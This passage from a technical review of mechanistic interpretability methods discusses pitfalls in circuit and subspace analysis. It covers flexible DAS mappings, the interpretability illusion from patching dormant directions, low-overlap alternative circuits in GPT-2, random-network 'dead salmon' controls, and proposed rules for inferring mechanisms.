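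Flexible mappings can also hide where a computation happens. On the equality task that Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, linear mappings matched the two intermediate equalities much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear mappings matched them almost perfectly in every layer, so the score no longer indicated where the computation happens. In practice, though, flexible mappings didn't fit every hypothesis. The score for an algorithm that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with every mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the mapping they trained.

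Requiring a linear mapping avoids the worst cases of this problem, but it relies on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. A linear search may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a non-linear search may find variables that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the mapping should be.

### A direction that the network does not use

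Linear searches can produce false positives too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied what happens when researchers patch a single direction $v$ instead of a whole component. Patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

Replacing an activation's component along $v$ with its value from another prompt can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't store the relevant feature along $v$. This can happen when $v$ combines two unrelated directions. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later computation. The second can change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts, so it normally doesn't contribute to the difference between their answers.

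For example, suppose the unread value is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, while the dormant value is 0 on both:

| What the researcher patches from A into B | Unread value | Dormant value | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | No |
| The unread direction | 1 | 0 | No |
| The dormant direction | −1 | 0 | No |
| The whole activation | 1 | 0 | No |
| The diagonal between the two directions | 0 | 1 | Yes |

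The patch sets the dormant value to 1, although it was not 1 on either prompt. This creates the signal the researcher was looking for and makes the diagonal seem to carry the feature.

This illusion can easily arise in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect downstream. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position signal, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also used DAS to find a direction that does carry the signal, which they confirmed with further experiments on how the model uses that direction. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

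The same mechanism may explain why a small edit to one layer's weights can change a fact that a language model states, even when that layer does not seem to store the fact. Earlier researchers had made such edits, and Makelov and colleagues showed that they can work by activating a dormant direction.

Alternatively, the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it in the example could both carry the feature, with effects that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

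According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in part, in a 2024 reply, that the explanations DAS produces still allow researchers to predict and control a model's behaviour. This is a good defence if control is the goal, but it doesn't help a researcher trace the circuit upstream. Looking for what makes the diagonal differ between the prompts would lead them to the source of the value that no later component uses.

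The singular directions used to trace attention avoid this fault because they come from the weights a head uses to compute its queries and keys. Path patching avoids it by replacing a component's whole output.

### Different circuits for the same task

Unguided searches face a different problem, because a model may contain many edge sets that pass the same test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits in GPT-2 that had as little in common as possible. They learned a mask over the edges by minimising

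$$E_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, E_{\text{size}} + \beta\, E_{\text{rest}} + \gamma\, E_{\text{reuse}}$$

The first three terms favour a circuit that does the task, uses few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. The last term penalises edges that an earlier circuit used. Each circuit was tested with all other edges set to zero.

Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were right on every IOI prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has several distinct mechanisms for one task, and that all of them are active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage.

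They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A large model has so many possible edge sets that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences in output won't change the prediction.

However, the two IOI circuits seem less independent than their overlap implies. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the remaining model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Some of the 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or active edges outside the second circuit may interfere with it.

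The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found also had 11 edges in common, out of an average of about 930. Twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 edges alone were more than 90% accurate, and just three of them reached 86.7%. These three run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

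Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. With no input to its queries or keys, it presumably attends equally to every token, so it would lower "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary". The three-edge circuit could therefore find the answer by counting names, without the Name Movers that the full model uses. In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the edges form a single path, which one cut should block.

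Chen and colleagues also barred their search from using the three edges. The search then found no circuit more than 80% accurate on IOI as a whole, but it found accurate circuits for each name order separately. This result fits the evidence from Franco and colleagues that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits differ by name order, and it is better evidence of alternative routes than low overlap is.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence about mechanisms. They ran ACDC on their copying task, which varied how common the tokens were, three times for each of five token samples in each of five models. In the largest model, circuits from different samples shared 37% of their combined edges, but circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of sample shared only 38%. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search on fresh examples.

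They then tested whether the differences affected the computation:

- Edges found with only one kind of sample improved accuracy on the others 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, edges that appeared for at least three of the five samples recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- In the same four models, replacing the internal state at the final token with one from a different frequency group gave the predicted answer at least 94% of the time.

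To check whether these tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other was to recall it from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The tests detected this in all six, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

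Both papers reject treating one discovered circuit as the mechanism for a task, but they disagree about what a second circuit shows. Chen and colleagues treat different edges as a different mechanism, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues also require evidence that the computation differs. The second standard is sounder, but the experiments used different tasks and models, and only Chen and colleagues forced their circuits to overlap less. Bayat Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that their results can't rule out several independent routes within a model. Applying their transfer and swap tests to the low-overlap IOI circuits would help settle whether those circuits are different mechanisms.

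Stricter goals can reduce the number of acceptable circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different random seeds, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% if the circuits only had to get the answer right, and by 34% if they had to reproduce the model's full output distribution.

### Controls with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses to human emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some seemed significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks by running the whole analysis on networks that cannot contain the hypothesized mechanism.

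Researchers create $B$ versions of the network with random weights, apply the same method to each, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks can be enough to meet the usual 5% threshold, because the lowest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tests this on probes rather than circuits. Probes trained on each layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is present in the words themselves, but a probe's success there does not show that the model learned to compute it during training.

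This control would reject the non-linear mappings in Sutter and colleagues' IOI experiments, because they score just as well on random networks. It would probably not detect the subspace illusion, because the false direction in the MLP depends on a signal that the trained model passes between other components, and a random network would have no such signal. The control also cannot distinguish between the thousands of explanations of the XOR network, because a random network would rarely compute XOR.

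Researchers can also use narrower controls. They can randomise a single block to see whether a result depends on that block, or use a partly trained model to see when in training the result appears.

### Tests on which rival explanations disagree

When several explanations fit the trained network, researchers need an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of the problem. A network copies its input $X$ to two components, A and B, and outputs "A or B". If researchers set everything outside the circuit to 0, a circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all give the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which has both components, and leaves no reason to choose between the other two.

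If we set A to 1 while $X$ is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

Kissane and colleagues used a test of this kind to correct the account of the position signal in IOI. They needed a specific rival hypothesis to know which word of the prompt to change. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of picking one.

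### Rules for inferring a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to propose rules for moving from a result to a claim about a mechanism:

- Ask how far the result depends on the way it was measured.
- Treat the choice of neurons, features, heads or circuits as a hypothesis, and check whether another level explains the behaviour better.
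- Separate information that is present from information that the network uses.
- Separate the finding that a component matters from a claim about what it does.
- After working out what the components do, test how they depend on each other.
- Repeat the tests under other conditions to see which parts of the explanation stay the same, and reconsider the choice of components if necessary.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fifth rule. Neurons on both sides of a brain area stay active while a mouse prepares to move. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. This showed that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Testing possible duplicates separately and then together can show whether attention heads compensate for each other in a similar way.

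The rules identify gaps in an argument but don't specify how much evidence closes them. For example, to test whether a network uses some information, Hu and colleagues suggest changing that information and checking whether downstream computation changes as expected. A false direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe can pass this test if the researcher checks only the output. The rule about what a component does is more demanding because it requires predicting which intermediate values should change and which should not.

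### Which methods are most exposed

Flexible mappings and false directions are mainly a risk for hypothesis-led methods that learn where a variable is stored. These methods adjust the location until the network behaves as the hypothesis predicts, so they can find a location that appears to confirm a wrong hypothesis. If a researcher then traces upstream from that location, the error carries into every later step. The manual IOI trace was less vulnerable because it patched whole heads, although its labels could still exclude real inputs.

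Having several candidate circuits is a bigger problem for unguided search, which can choose between them only by its score and a preference for small circuits. A hypothesis about one component adds a constraint, because the circuit must also explain that component's behaviour. This helps only if the hypothesis is right about which inputs matter. A researcher who stops looking after finding one component that adequately supplies an input can also miss others that supply the same input, just as ACDC can.

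Ambiguous labels affect both approaches about equally. An unguided search can't produce a wrong label while it runs, but someone still has to interpret the circuit afterwards. In the XOR example, even a researcher who had picked the right circuit out of the 85 would typically have had hundreds of valid labellings to choose from.
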